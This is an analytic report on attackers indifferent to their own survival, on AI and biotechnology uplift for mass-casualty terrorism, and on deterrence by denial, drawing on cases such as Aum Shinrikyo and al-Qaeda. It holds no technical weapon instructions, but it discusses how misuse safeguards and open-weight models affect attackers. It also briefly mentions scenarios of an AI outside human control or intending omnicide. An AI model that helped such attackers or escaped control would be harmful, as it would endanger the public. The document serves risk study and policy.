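# Non-state actors, dangerous AI capabilities and attackers indifferent to their own survival

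## What is an actor indifferent to its own survival?

An actor is indifferent to its own survival if the prospect of its own death or destruction does not affect its decision to attack. Such actors make it harder to protect against mass violence, because much of that protection relies on threats of prison, retaliation, the attacker's death or the ruin of the organisation behind the attack, and threats work only on someone who has something to lose. In the past, a lone attacker who had stopped caring about living could usually kill only the people within reach of a gun or a bomb. Biotechnology and, more recently, artificial intelligence (AI) have led researchers to ask what happens if that limit disappears.

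The subject draws on terrorism studies, arms control and AI safety, and each field has its own vocabulary.

### The basic terms

A *non-state actor* is a person or group that acts without a government's authority. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540* (2004), which requires every state to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from non-state actors, uses nearly the same definition. Under the resolution, the term depends on what someone is doing rather than on who employs them, so a government scientist who steals a sample from her laboratory for private ends is a non-state actor.

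*Proliferation* is the spread of something dangerous to more holders. The resolution uses the word for weapons and the means of delivering them, while with AI it refers to the spread of an ability. Copying house keys is an everyday example, because each copy lets another person get in and the owner rarely gets all the copies back.

A *dangerous capability* is an ability of an AI system that could materially help someone cause mass harm, above all in biology, chemistry or cyberattack. Most such abilities also have good uses. *Model Capability Assessment and Safeguards for Biological Weaponization* (2026) quotes a warning from OpenAI that an ability to reason about biological data could help "people with minimal expertise" create biological threats. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes the same worry on a larger scale, that AI might let terrorists carry out attacks that only nation-states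 could manage before. Both statements are forecasts, and they need evidence about what AI adds in practice.

That addition is called *uplift*, which means how much more successful a person is at a task with AI than without it. If a novice baker gets four loaves in ten to rise with a cookbook, and six in ten with the cookbook and an AI system that answers questions, the uplift is two loaves in ten. An uplift study, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines it, makes this comparison systematically, comparing people who have the model with a baseline such as people who have only the internet. The choice of baseline affects the result, because a model may help a lot compared with having no resources but add little to what a search engine provides. A small gain in percentage points can also be important when the potential harm is large enough. For example, a rise from one success in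 a thousand attempts to three in a thousand is a gain of only 0.2 percentage points, but it triples the number of successes.

What a provider can do about misuse depends on where the model runs. A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers it learns in training, which determine how it turns an input into an output. An *open-weight model* is one whose weights anyone can download and run on suitable hardware. *Safeguards* are the refusals, filters, monitoring and account rules by which a provider tries to prevent misuse. Most of them work only when the model stays on the provider's servers, where the provider can see each request and refuse it. IISD's *Expert report identifies AI risks, recommends solutions*, a summary of the safety report, notes that misuse is harder to prevent and to trace when the weights are open.

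*Trusted access* is a scheme that gives only vetted users access to a model's most sensitive abilities. A *chokepoint* is a scarce input or step that an attacker needs and that others can control.

*Deterrence* means preventing an act by changing what the would-be attacker expects from it. A shopkeeper who puts up a sign promising to prosecute thieves is using *deterrence by punishment*, the threat of a penalty afterwards. A shopkeeper who keeps the razor blades in a locked cabinet is using *deterrence by denial*, because thieves who see the cabinet expect to fail and don't try. Unlike the sign, the cabinet also obstructs thieves who aren't deterred. Punishment therefore requires more of the adversary than denial does. According to *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025), the adversary must be able to perceive the threat, weigh the penalty and change its behaviour to avoid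 it. The passage concerns a hypothetical AI system outside human control, but these requirements apply equally well to people.

### Whose survival?

"Survival" can refer to at least four things: the attacker's own life, the group the attacker belongs to, the people the attacker claims to speak for (a nation, a class, a faith), and humanity as a whole. Attackers who have accepted their own death often care intensely about the other three.

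The suicide bomber is the plainest example, but the organisation that sends the bomber usually wants to survive, recruit, raise money and eventually hold power. In *Agential Risks*, a paper on the kinds of people who might try to destroy the world, Torres (2016) points out that suicide bombers and the kamikaze pilots of the Second World War (who acted for a state) give up their own lives so that their group will survive. Torres adds that al-Qaeda is not suicidal, although it has sent many people to their deaths. Whether "the attacker" is indifferent to survival therefore depends on whether the phrase refers to the bomber or the commanders.

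The states of mind differ as much as the objects. Someone may be willing to die for a result, want to die, not care whether they die, or want everyone to die. The table sets out a typical case of each, though real actors fit these categories less neatly.

| Attitude | Own life | Its group | People it claims to speak for | Humanity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Willing to die for a result (a bomber whom an organisation sends) | Values it, but will give it up | Wants it to last | Wants them to prosper | Assumes that it goes on |
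| Wanting to die (a cult that plans collective suicide) | Wants it to end | Wants it to end | Usually has none | Leaves it alone |
| Not caring (a lone attacker with no plan of escape) | Gives it no weight | Usually has none | Usually has none | May never think about it |
| Wanting everyone to die (an omnicidal actor) | Varies: some plan to survive | Varies: some want it to inherit the Earth | Wants them dead, or speaks for no human group | Wants it to end, or nearly |

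The bomber in the first row sees death as a real loss, and will accept it only for a result that seems both worth dying for and achievable. For someone who wants to die, a threat of death is closer to an offer. The person in the third row doesn't care either way whether they live or die. The three are psychologically very different, but once the bomber has accepted death, a threat against their lives doesn't change what any of them does. Indifference here therefore describes how people choose, not necessarily how they feel.

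Some religious believers may care a great deal about survival, as they understand it, and still be indifferent to bodily death for practical purposes. *Existential Terrorism* (Kallenborn and Ackerman, 2023), a study of whether terrorists could destroy humanity, describes believers who accept that all physical life will end but trust that something immortal in them will remain or pass to a higher existence. A threat to their bodies would not threaten what they want to keep. The 39 members of the Heaven's Gate group who killed themselves in March 1997 expected to board a spacecraft. They attacked nobody, which shows that a wish to die does not in itself make someone a danger to others.

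Writers use "omnicidal", the key word in the last row of the table, in different ways. In this report, an *omnicidal actor* is one who wants all or nearly all people to die. Torres defines an omnicidal agent as one who wants every *other* human to die, and treats the agent's own death separately. An agent who deliberately tries to cause extinction must also be suicidal, a combination Torres calls "true omnicide". Torres's paper uses "suicidal" for anyone who places no value on surviving the catastrophe, including people who merely do not care whether they survive. As of 2016, Torres knew of no notable group that had combined the two tendencies.

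Omnicidal groups that do want to live are easier to find. Kallenborn and Ackerman mention RISE, a radical environmental group that sought to kill off humanity and repopulate the Earth with a small band of enlightened revolutionaries. Its members intended to survive, so in principle a threat to their lives could have deterred them. The same threat would not have deterred a despairing gunman who wanted to attack only one building, so the scale of the harm someone wants to cause is weak evidence of whether they fear death.

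An actor can cause an omnicide without intending to kill everyone. In *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, Critch and Tsimerman (2025) define an omnicide as an event in which all or almost all humans are killed. They sort scenarios by whether anyone intended to kill and, if so, whether that was a state, an institution, an individual or an AI system. They count an event as intentional even if the killers meant to destroy only some people and the harm then spread to nearly everyone. This follows the legal doctrine of transferred intent, which holds a murderer responsible for killing bystanders too. In one scenario, a company with a vaccine for its own staff releases a pathogen as a bargaining chip in a conflict with governments. Most of humanity dies, although the staff want to live and a search for people who hate humanity would not identify them.

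Motive is an unreliable guide to how to classify an actor. In *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists*, Torres (2023) distinguishes four aims that a dangerous agent might have: killing a large part of the population, destroying civilisation, setting off global violence or an apocalyptic war, and causing extinction. Torres argues that these aims are largely independent of motive. For example, two people may both be convinced that industry is ruining the planet, while one wants humanity gone and the other, like the American bomber Ted Kaczynski, wants only the technology gone.

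Torres's two accounts of the Islamic State show how hard it is to classify such actors in practice. *Agential Risks* places the group among apocalyptic movements that have advocated "something along the lines of omnicide", because of its prophecies about a final battle. Four months later, *Who would destroy the world?* (Torres, 2016) used it as an example of the opposite, arguing that most terrorists have goals that require humanity to survive. On this account, an Islamic State that used weapons of total destruction would wreck its own plan for Muslim control of the Middle East, just as the Irish Republican Army could not have reclaimed Northern Ireland by annihilating mankind. Both descriptions have some merit. A movement can preach the end of the world while running a government that collects taxes, and even its leaders may not have settled which of the two would guide their decisions in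 a crisis.

### Is omnicide terrorism?

In ordinary speech, anyone who tried to kill everybody would be a terrorist. Many formal definitions fit such a person poorly, because they treat terrorism as a kind of communication in which the victims are a means of frightening or coercing somebody else. For example, START, a research centre at the University of Maryland, compiles the Global Terrorism Database using criteria that include evidence of an intention to coerce, intimidate or convey some other message to an audience larger than the immediate victims. If the intended victims are everyone, there is no larger human audience.

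An attack with no intended audience can still be included in the database, because an incident needs to meet only two of START's three criteria. The other two are a political, economic, religious or social goal, and conduct outside international humanitarian law. A sect that tried to end the world because it believed God had commanded it would qualify on those two. A man who wanted everyone dead out of private despair probably would not, even if he used the same weapon with the same result, because he has no such goal and meets only the criterion about humanitarian law.

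Kallenborn and Ackerman ask "who would hear the message?" if every human is dead. They first try to save the strict definition by arguing that the attacker only has to intend to send a message, whether or not anyone receives it, and that the addressee might be God, nature, a future species or an alien race. They add that an attack meant to provoke others into action also carries a tacit message, as when the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to set off an apocalyptic war. The first argument stretches the idea of an audience somewhat, because nobody supposes that the attacker hopes to intimidate nature. The second is sound, but it covers only attackers who need other people to complete the destruction.

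They do not rely much on either argument. They say it would be odd to ignore the most extreme non-state violence because it does not meet a requirement about messaging, so they include any extremist violence by any non-state actor, even where the strict term would be mass murder. This seems the right choice for studying risk, but much of what is known about terrorism concerns groups that bargain with an audience and have to keep their supporters, and those findings may not apply to someone who has no supporters and wants no concessions.

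Law can avoid the dispute over the word "terrorist" by not making its prohibitions depend on it. The Security Council did roughly this in 2004 when it required states to prohibit *any* non-state actor from acquiring or using the listed weapons, "in particular for terrorist purposes". Terrorism is the main case in view, but it is not a condition. Datan (2005) observed in *Security Council Resolution 1540* that the resolution does not rely on any definition of "terrorist" for its implementation. The same prohibition therefore covers a despairing loner and an armed movement.

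### What protection assumes about the attacker

The distinctions above matter in practice because some protections depend on the attacker's wish to live and others do not. The prospect of being shot at the scene does. A threat to destroy an organisation depends on somebody wanting the organisation to last, which may be true of a bomber's commanders but cannot be true of a man who belongs to no organisation. A locked laboratory freezer, an AI model that refuses a request and a supplier who will not sell a necessary ingredient can all fail, but not because the attacker is ready to die.

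## Who has sought mass death without regard for survival, and why did they mostly fail?

Very few people on record have wanted mass death without caring who survived. Most of the groups in studies of extreme terrorism expected somebody to survive, usually themselves. They also killed far fewer people than they intended, and researchers disagree about how reassuring that is.

### Who would want to destroy the world?

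In *Agential Risks*, Torres imagines that every citizen of Earth has a doomsday button and asks who would press it. Fewer kinds of people would do so than one might suspect, Torres argues, because states and political terrorists want to change humanity and would gain nothing from its disappearance. A danger needs both a tool and somebody willing to use it, so a peaceable species with many doomsday machines might be safer than a warlike species with only one.

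The people who might press the button include environmental extremists, apocalyptic believers and what Torres calls idiosyncratic actors, who act for personal reasons. Torres suspects that this last group has the most potential members. Two examples are Eric Harris and Dylan Klebold, the teenagers who killed 13 people and then themselves in the Columbine school massacre of 1999. Torres thinks it plausible that they would have pressed the button. That conclusion seems hasty, because by Torres's own account they wanted an attack as spectacular as the Oklahoma City bombing and wanted to show other people who was in charge. Both aims required other people to survive the attack.

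An attacker can be indifferent to his own survival and still try to spare other people. Marvin Heemeyer, a Colorado welder, may be an example. After a long zoning dispute, he drove an armoured bulldozer through his town in 2004, wrecked buildings for more than two hours and then shot himself. Nobody else died, and residents who sympathised with him said he had gone out of his way not to hurt anyone.

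Torres later distinguished four aims, ranging from mass killing to extinction, which don't correspond one-to-one with these motives. Kallenborn and Ackerman instead look for beliefs that a whole group could share, and find three that might lead a group to try to destroy humanity.

*Cathartic utopianism* is the belief that a corrupt world must be destroyed before a better one can begin. It appears at the extremes of most major religions, in new religious movements and among some groups that expect salvation from space. Most passive believers are content to prepare and let outside forces destroy the world, while dangerous believers think they have to start the destruction themselves.

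*Extreme environmentalists* want humanity, or at least civilisation, gone so that the rest of nature can flourish. The Finnish activist Pentti Linkola said that he would press a button and sacrifice himself without hesitating if it meant millions of people would die. That comes closer than most to indifference to his own survival, but it was only a remark, and millions are a small part of humanity.

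*Strong negative utilitarianism* is a moral theory that judges actions only by how much suffering they prevent. As R. N. Smart pointed out in 1958, it seems to recommend a "benevolent world-exploder", since dead people do not suffer. In 2023 Kallenborn and Ackerman knew of no non-state actor that had explicitly adopted this view, but their statement has been out of date since a fertility clinic in Palm Springs was bombed in 2025.

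These beliefs differ in who is expected or meant to survive. Cathartic utopians usually expect a chosen few to rebuild, or some immortal part of themselves to live on. Environmental extremists want animals to survive, and some want people to survive too, but without modern technology. Only a negative utilitarian would consider any survivor a failure, and negative utilitarianism was the only one of these beliefs for which Kallenborn and Ackerman had no example.

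In 2025 the US Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) began using the term *nihilistic violent extremists* for people who commit crimes in pursuit of political, social or religious goals that come mainly from a hatred of society at large and a wish to see it collapse in indiscriminate chaos. Despite the name, the definition requires a goal. That goal need not involve mass death, since a society can collapse while most of its members survive. The definition also doesn't specify whether attackers intend to survive, so it covers both those who are eager to die and those who plan to escape. The category therefore overlaps with indifference to one's own survival, but an investigator could not infer one from the other.

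### Why groups matter

Kallenborn and Ackerman have little doubt that, among eight billion people, a few will come to see killing everyone as the way out of their troubles. Someone in deep despair might want a murder-suicide on the largest possible scale, or a person with severe mental illness might hear a command to end the world. Kallenborn and Ackerman are reassured that a group can do far more than an individual, and that a group has to agree. People often join ordinary terrorist organisations because of family, romance or a taste for excitement, but such reasons would rarely lead anyone to pursue worldwide destruction. The members would need a shared ideology that supported this goal, and few ideologies do.

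This argument has a gap, because a leader can hide a project's purpose from most of the people working on it. A hundred people might help build something that only five of them would knowingly use. But such secrecy has drawbacks, as Aum Shinrikyo found.

Terrorists who want to cause a catastrophe also need a way to do it, and Kallenborn and Ackerman describe three. In one, an *existential attack*, the terrorists cause the catastrophe themselves or trick states into causing it. Kallenborn and Ackerman consider biological weapons the only existing weapons that could even plausibly let a group do this alone, because living organisms can copy themselves and some spread from person to person. Even then, nature and public health measures make it hard for any disease to wipe out humanity, and experts disagree about whether advances in biotechnology will let terrorists overcome these obstacles.

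An *existential spoiler* is an attack on a measure that would have saved everyone. For example, a man with a truck bomb could in principle delay a mission to deflect an asteroid. That takes little skill, but it matters only if an asteroid is approaching and no backup rocket is available. *Systemic harm* occurs when a terrible attack leaves governments too distracted or weak to deal with some other danger, which must arise before they recover.

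Kallenborn and Ackerman conclude that the likelihood of terrorists causing existential harm is "extremely low, at least in the near to medium term". They warn that it may not stay so low in a shorter version of the argument, the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Determining the True Extent of Terrorism's Existential Threat*. By existential harm they mean human extinction, the global collapse of civilisation, or something very close to them. They think even a nuclear explosion in New York would probably fall short of that, so their conclusion does not rule out an attack that kills a million people. The conclusion also dates from 2023 and relies heavily on what terrorists could do then.

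### Whom did they expect to survive?

Aum Shinrikyo is the usual example of a group that wanted to end the world. Its leader, Asahara Shoko, turned to violence after the cult failed to win seats in the Japanese parliament. According to the Irregular Warfare Initiative article, he hoped to start a war between the United States and the Soviet Union and expected to emerge from it as a new Christ. Such a war might have killed most of humanity, but Asahara was not indifferent to his own survival, because his role as messiah depended on him and at least a few followers living through it.

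The members of RISE, the Chicago environmental group of the 1970s, also intended to survive. Kallenborn and Ackerman point out that the group's plan to repopulate the Earth ruled out some methods, because its members needed a planet that could still support them.

Al-Qaeda's case is better documented, and its interest in weapons of mass destruction was serious. *Al-Qaeda and WMD Terrorism* (Harmouch, 2026) recounts that when US forces entered the group's compounds in Afghanistan in 2001, they found laboratories, videotapes of experiments, and writings on chemical and biological warfare. The nuclear security specialist Matthew Bunn told Canadian parliamentarians that al-Qaeda repeatedly tried to get stolen nuclear material and recruit people with weapons expertise (openparliament.ca). Shortly before the attacks of 11 September 2001, it was testing conventional explosives for its nuclear programme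 in the Afghan desert. Bunn found the details, which are still classified, more sensible than he had expected of terrorists.

Al-Qaeda does not appear to have come close to a nuclear weapon. In a September 2026 article for the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, terrorism analyst Peter Bergen describes a meeting between Osama bin Laden and Sultan Bashiruddin Mahmood, a Pakistani nuclear scientist who had lost his post in 1999 because of his militant views. Mahmood showed bin Laden a sketch of a bomb. Bin Laden claimed to have the material for one, but this was almost certainly false, and al-Qaeda had very likely bought radioactive waste instead.

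In November 2001 bin Laden told a Pakistani journalist that al-Qaeda had chemical and nuclear weapons "as deterrent". He was probably bluffing, but calling them a deterrent implied that he had something to protect. Although he sent individual followers to die, he expected his movement and the Muslims he claimed to speak for to outlast any attack.

The anthrax letters of 2001 fit the label least. They went to journalists and members of Congress and killed five people. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a US government researcher on biological weapons with access to highly secure laboratories, had sent them alone. He killed himself in 2008 before any trial, so no court has tested the finding. If it is right, he was a non-state actor even though he worked for the government. The letters contained the phrases "Death to America" and "Allah is great", which pointed investigators towards jihadists,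 and someone who shifts the blame usually intends to survive. Nothing about the choice of targets suggests a wish to kill humanity.

None of these four cases is a good example of an attacker who did not care who survived. The people who had clearly stopped caring about their own lives, such as the Columbine killers and Heemeyer, had local grievances and ordinary tools. This is only mildly reassuring, because the sample is skewed. Investigators and historians mostly learn about organisations, which recruit, spend money and leave documents, and people who build organisations tend to have plans for the future. A lone person who wanted everyone dead but lacked the means might leave no trace in the literature.

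### How Aum Shinrikyo failed

Aum had tens of thousands of followers and hundreds of millions of dollars in donations, and it recruited among Japan's best-educated people. Bleek, of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, describes its biological programme as the most extensive that any non-state group is known to have run, but almost nothing came of it.

In late June 1993, residents near the cult's Tokyo headquarters began to complain of a foul smell. Officials recorded a mist coming off the roof and took a sample from the outside of the building, but they did not know what the mist was. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why COVID probably hasn’t helped bioterrorists, despite fears* (2022), members did not admit until after the 1995 subway attack that they had been trying to release anthrax.

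Richard Danzig and colleagues studied the cult's weapons work in a 2011 report. The researchers Marshall and Juelich drew on that report and on interviews with former members for an article in the defence magazine *War on the Rocks* on 20 November 2026. They blame the failure on both the cult's choice of experts and the way it ran itself. Овчинский (2026) retells their article at length in Russian in *ИИ и биотерроризм* ("AI and Bioterrorism").

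Asahara put Seiichi Endo in charge of the biological programme because he seemed to have the right education. Endo had studied veterinary medicine and had begun, but not finished, postgraduate work in virology. The cult, however, worked mostly with bacteria and their toxins, not viruses. Endo had trouble obtaining or producing a dangerous strain. He knew even less about engineering and large-scale production, and he gave important tasks to members with no biological training.

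The cult's structure made matters worse. Secrecy kept people with relevant knowledge away from problems they might have solved. The hierarchy gave technical decisions to people who could not judge them, and rivalry encouraged members to use projects before testing them properly. The cult once considered buying commercial equipment for its attacks, but delivery would have taken about two months. Asahara thought that was too long and ordered his followers to build the equipment themselves. His personal physician, Tomomasa Nakagawa, recalled that the homemade machine broke down repeatedly.

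Aum's chemical programme did better than its biological one. The cult produced the nerve agent sarin and used it to kill at least seven people in the city of Matsumoto in 1994. The following year, its members released sarin in the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring thousands. Danzig and colleagues concluded that chemical weapons were more accessible to a terrorist group than biological ones. Both programmes had the same money, leader and habits of secrecy, so bad management alone cannot explain why the biological work failed so much more completely. The difference was probably partly because biology was harder and partly because the cult had someone better suited to the chemical work. Masami Tsuchiya, who led the sarin work, had a graduate degree in chemistry.

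Even the chemical attack was only a modest success for a group with such resources. The subway was crowded and enclosed, yet most of the people who breathed the gas survived. Bergen takes the attack as evidence that terrorists with scientific knowledge and a great deal of money could cause panic but not build a true weapon of mass destruction.

Bleek finds that repeated disappointments did not dissuade the cult's members, and that facing no consequences for their earlier actions emboldened them. He suggests treating failed attacks as possible warnings of later, more successful ones. If someone had identified the mist over the cult's headquarters in 1993, the police would have had well over a year to act before the subway attack.

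### If Aum failed, who could succeed?

Marshall and Juelich have repeatedly heard police officers and security specialists argue that Aum's failures show warnings about bioterrorism must be exaggerated. Aum had money, infrastructure, scientifically educated members and leaders willing to cause mass harm. On this argument, it was better placed than any other terrorist organisation to develop a large-scale biological weapon, and since it kept failing, a weaker group should fail too.

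The argument assumes that Aum was well placed in the respects that matter and that whatever stopped it can still stop a similar group now. Marshall and Juelich dispute both assumptions.

They dispute the assumption that Aum was well placed, arguing that an organisation can have some of the expertise it needs and lack the rest. A biological weapons programme needs knowledge from several sciences and branches of engineering, more than one person is likely to have, so the presence of biologists in Aum is very little evidence that it had the knowledge for the tasks it set itself. Al-Qaeda made a similar mistake when it hoped that recruiting one specialist would be the quickest and cheapest route to a programme. Abdur Rauf Ahmed, the microbiologist it found, complained that he was short of resources, staff and time. He was also unwilling to do any laboratory work himself.

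Marshall and Juelich argue that AI makes groups today less dependent on recruiting experts for their knowledge. A group that lacks an engineer might get some of an engineer's knowledge from a language model. They believe AI could also help with the organisational failures, and they offer evidence that violent groups already use it this way. Juelich interviewed 27 former members of Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist group, and found that its factions had set up specialised units that use AI to answer hard questions, pass on instructions and learn from operations that went wrong. A former commander says that "trial and error can kill you" but AI "gives you accuracy" in *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, Juelich's own account of the interviews in Homeland Security News Wire.

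This criticism of the hopeful lesson is persuasive. One badly run programme, with a virologist leading a bacterial project, is poor evidence about a group that chooses its people better or gets better advice. But the criticism does not show that such a group would succeed. Boko Haram used AI for conventional fighting, and running an insurgency more efficiently is very different from the work Endo failed at. Juelich writes that the known cases have not reached the threshold of catastrophe.

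AI would also help with some of Aum's faults much more than with others. Secrecy is the handicap it is most likely to reduce, because a member who can ask a chatbot has less need to bring in an outsider who might go to the police, though the company that runs the chatbot may see the question. Rivalry and hierarchy look harder to fix. Asahara could have recognized without a language model that using an untested homemade machine was a gamble. He could have waited two months but chose not to, and better advice is of little use to a leader who gives such orders. The history of one cult cannot establish how much today's systems add to a person's practical ability, which has to be tested by experiment.

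### The warnings after 2001

Fear of terrorists with weapons of mass destruction has misled governments before, and Bergen argues that it did so disastrously after 11 September 2001. The anthrax letters arrived within weeks of the attacks and seemed to show that terrorists were using such weapons in the United States. News of Mahmood's meeting with bin Laden added to the alarm, and Vice President Dick Cheney began travelling with a full biohazard suit. In March 2003 the United States invaded Iraq on the false premise that Saddam Hussein had such weapons and might give them to al-Qaeda. By the figures Bergen cites, the invasion and the civil war that followed killed some 200,000 Iraqi civilians and more than 4,400 American service members.

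The war also helped to produce the alliance it was meant to prevent, as some of Saddam's former officials joined jihadists in al-Qaeda in Iraq. The group set off a series of chlorine bombs in 2006 and 2007. Charles Faddis, who led the CIA's operations against the bombers, said that all the deaths came from the explosions and none from the chlorine. The group later grew into the Islamic State, which at its height had about 30,000 fighters and taxed a population larger than New York City's. It used chlorine dozens of times and made low-concentration mustard gas, but it never built an effective chemical weapons programme. Several would-be attackers tried to make the poison ricin, including an Islamic State supporter in Cologne in 2018, but none of those Bergen lists got as far as using it.

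Bergen sets this record beside attacks with ordinary means:

| Attack | Attacker | Means | People killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokyo subway, 1995 | Aum Shinrikyo | Sarin | 13 |
| Letters in the United States, 2001 | A leading government researcher, according to the FBI | Anthrax | 5 |
| Orlando nightclub, 2016 | One man without training from any group | Semi-automatic weapons | 49 |
| Manhattan, 2017 | One man | Vehicle | 8 |
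| New Orleans, 2025 | One man | Truck | 14 |

The comparison slightly overstates how deadly guns are, because Orlando was the deadliest terrorist attack in the United States since 2001 and most shootings kill far fewer people. It also leaves out contagion, the main reason to worry about biological weapons. Neither sarin nor anthrax passes readily from one person to another, so each attack could kill only people whom the poison or the spores reached. Decades of small death tolls from such weapons are therefore weak evidence about how many people a contagious one could kill.

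Harmouch reads the same period differently, arguing that the discoveries in Afghanistan disproved the idea that al-Qaeda's interest in these weapons was theoretical or exaggerated. Harmouch and Bergen can both be right, because Harmouch's evidence is about what al-Qaeda wanted and had begun to try, while Bergen's is about what terrorists were able to make. Together they describe a movement whose ambitions far exceeded its abilities, which is also how Kallenborn and Ackerman describe those who want to destroy humanity.

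Bergen nevertheless believes that AI and synthetic biology may now close that gap. One of his reasons is that terrorists are often well educated. He and Swati Pandey examined 79 jihadists behind five major attacks between 1993 and 2005 and found that all the masterminds had university degrees. More than half of the 79 had attended university, and more than half of those had studied a scientific or technical subject. Bergen thinks such people are likely to understand parts of the new technology. He also points to recent laboratory results. In August 2026, for example, Stanford scientists announced that an AI program had designed 16 new viruses, none of them a pathogen.

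The point about education only weakly supports his conclusion. Militants were well educated throughout the years when, by his own account, their weapons kept failing. Scientific training has also spread far beyond militants without a matching rise in attacks. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* notes that the United States alone produces nearly 10,000 doctorates in the biological and biomedical sciences every year, and that the anthrax letters remain the country's deadliest biological attack of modern times. One explanation is that a general scientific education is not enough, in which case specialised help from AI might matter a great deal. The other is that hardly anyone with the skill wants to use it for an attack, in which case the danger depends on how many people have the motive and lack only the skill.

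Bergen's other reason is that this alarm feels real to him because AI industry leaders are raising it, whereas politicians raised the last one. This is a poor test. Industry leaders know their products better than politicians do, but they also profit when people believe those products are immensely powerful. Their alarm could also be sincere and still wrong, since the officials who were wrong about Iraq seem to have been truly afraid.

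Other specialists expect much less to change. An article in the Combating Terrorism Center's own journal, CTC Sentinel (2026), found that language models can make some terrorist activities more efficient and extend their scale, but found limited evidence of any fundamental change in terrorism. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, by Daniel Byman and V. S. Subrahmanian, explains why this might be so. Terrorist groups adopt proven tools and seldom invent new ones. Guns and several types of bomb accounted for over 80 per cent of terrorist attacks in the past decade because they are cheap and they work. A failed experiment wastes scarce money and embarrasses the group, and it may also expose the network to the police, alienate supporters or bring retaliation from a state.

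This is a good explanation of why al-Qaeda's successors mostly stayed with bombs and rifles. It applies less well to a loner who is indifferent to survival, because nearly every drawback on the list affects an organisation that wants to last. A loner has no supporters to alienate and no network to expose. He may still prefer a rifle, since it is far more likely to work than anything he could make in a laboratory, and he may get only one attempt. But that preference would weaken if the alternatives became more reliable.

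## What still deters someone who expects to die?

An attacker who does not expect to survive may still weigh his options, as a loner does when he chooses a rifle because it is more likely to work. Deterrence depends on that weighing, so it can still stop some people who have accepted death, but it has to rely on something other than their fear of dying.

### A rule for deciding whether to attack

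Suppose that someone attacks only if

pV − c − qL > 0

Here p is the chance that the attack succeeds, V is what success is worth to the attacker, and c is the money, time and effort the attempt takes. The chance of punishment is q, and L is the loss it would bring. Zero is the value of not attacking. The five variables are the attacker's own estimates, so a defence that nobody knows about cannot deter an attack, though it may still stop one.

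Trager and Zagorcheva (2006) state much the same rule in words in *Deterring Terrorism*. They write that a terrorist or supporter will hold back when the risks of detection and punishment outweigh the benefits of success multiplied by its probability. In these terms, deterrence by punishment raises q or L, while deterrence by denial lowers p or raises c.

An invented example shows what happens when an attacker does not fear death. Suppose V is 100, c is 4, q is 0.9 and the punishment is death.

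| Attacker | p | L | Sum | Attacks? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fears death | 0.1 | 50 | 10 − 4 − 45 = −39 | No |
| Indifferent to death | 0.1 | 0 | 10 − 4 − 0 = 6 | Yes |
| Indifferent to death, better defences | 0.03 | 0 | 3 − 4 − 0 = −1 | No |
| Welcomes death, better defences | 0.03 | −5 | 3 − 4 + 4.5 = 3.5 | Yes |

The threat of death easily deters an attacker who wants to survive. An attacker with the same plan who is indifferent to his own survival goes ahead, and a harsher penalty would not change his decision. Better defences that cut his chance of success to 3 per cent would deter him, because the attack would no longer be worth the effort.

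For the attacker who welcomes death, the sum is 100p + 0.5, which is positive even when p is zero, so denial can't deter him, though it can still make his attack fail.

One assumption behind that result is that the cost of trying is low. If it rose from 4 to 10, the sum would become 100p − 5.5, and even someone who welcomed death would not try unless his chance of success exceeded 5.5 per cent. Making preparation slower and more expensive can therefore deter people who would not be deterred by a low chance of success alone.

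The sum also assumes that only an attack can provide death as a reward, but someone who simply wants to die does not need to attack anyone, as the Heaven's Gate suicides showed. It should count only what dying in the attack offers over dying in some other way, such as fame or a martyr's place in heaven. These extra rewards may also depend on the attack succeeding. If the reward of 5 came only with success, the sum would be 105p − 4, and a chance of success below about 3.8 per cent would again deter the attacker.

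Denial works less well against someone who places an enormous value on success. An indifferent attacker does not attack when p is below c divided by V, which is 4 per cent in the example. If V were 10,000 instead of 100, the threshold would be 0.04 per cent. An omnicidal actor might value success so highly that hardly any defence would look strong enough to deter him.

### Does denial work on people who are ready to die?

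Denial can dissuade people who would die for a result only if they still care whether they get it. *Deterrence and Influence in Counterterrorism* (Davis and Jenkins, 2002) found that such people usually do. Davis and Jenkins wrote it for RAND, an American research institute, after a Pentagon research agency asked what al-Qaeda's members valued and how the United States could threaten it. They report that even hardened terrorists dislike operational risk, and that foot soldiers who would give their lives in a successful attack are unwilling to do so in a futile one.

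An imperfect defence can be enough, depending on how it fails. Davis and Jenkins distinguish a defence that leaves some routes unguarded from one that fails at random. Suppose a building has ten entrances. If guards stop every attacker at seven of them and nobody at the other three, a patient attacker can find an unguarded entrance, and his chances are unchanged. If guards at every entrance search seven visitors in ten, chosen at random, his chances fall by 70 per cent wherever he goes, as in the example's fall from 0.1 to 0.03.

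*Conceptualizing Deterrence of Terrorism in the Era of Strategic Competition* (Sin, 2024) reviews two decades of this research and describes how Alex Wilner and other scholars later extended denial to include resilience, meaning measures that reduce the impact of an attack that gets through. In the rule, resilience lowers V rather than p. An attacker who wants to paralyse a city gains less if the trains are running again the next morning. In a review of Wenger and Wilner's collection *Deterring Terrorism*, Elli Lieberman concluded that the most important lesson of its essays on weapons of mass destruction was that deterrence theory should shift its emphasis from punishment to denial.

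Deterrence by denial has a mixed record. In *Managing Non-State Threats with Cumulative Deterrence-by-Denial* (2017), Kirchofer credits Israel with considerable but incomplete success in deterring the Palestinian groups Fatah and Hamas by repeatedly frustrating their attacks. Hamas's attack of October 2023 makes that success look temporary at best. Trager and Zagorcheva had already warned that a group may hold back only while it builds the capability for a larger strike.

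Al-Qaeda also kept plotting against airliners in 2006 and 2009, when they were among the best-guarded civilian targets in the world. One explanation is that even a failed attack on an airliner brings publicity. If failure were worth 5 in the example, an indifferent attacker with a 3 per cent chance of success would get 3 from the chance of success and nearly 5 from the chance of failure. The total would exceed his cost of 4, so he would attack. Defences can also divert an attacker to a less protected target, which helps the people they protect but not necessarily anyone else.

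It is hard to say how often denial has worked, because an attack that somebody thought about and dropped leaves little trace.

### Who decides on a suicide attack?

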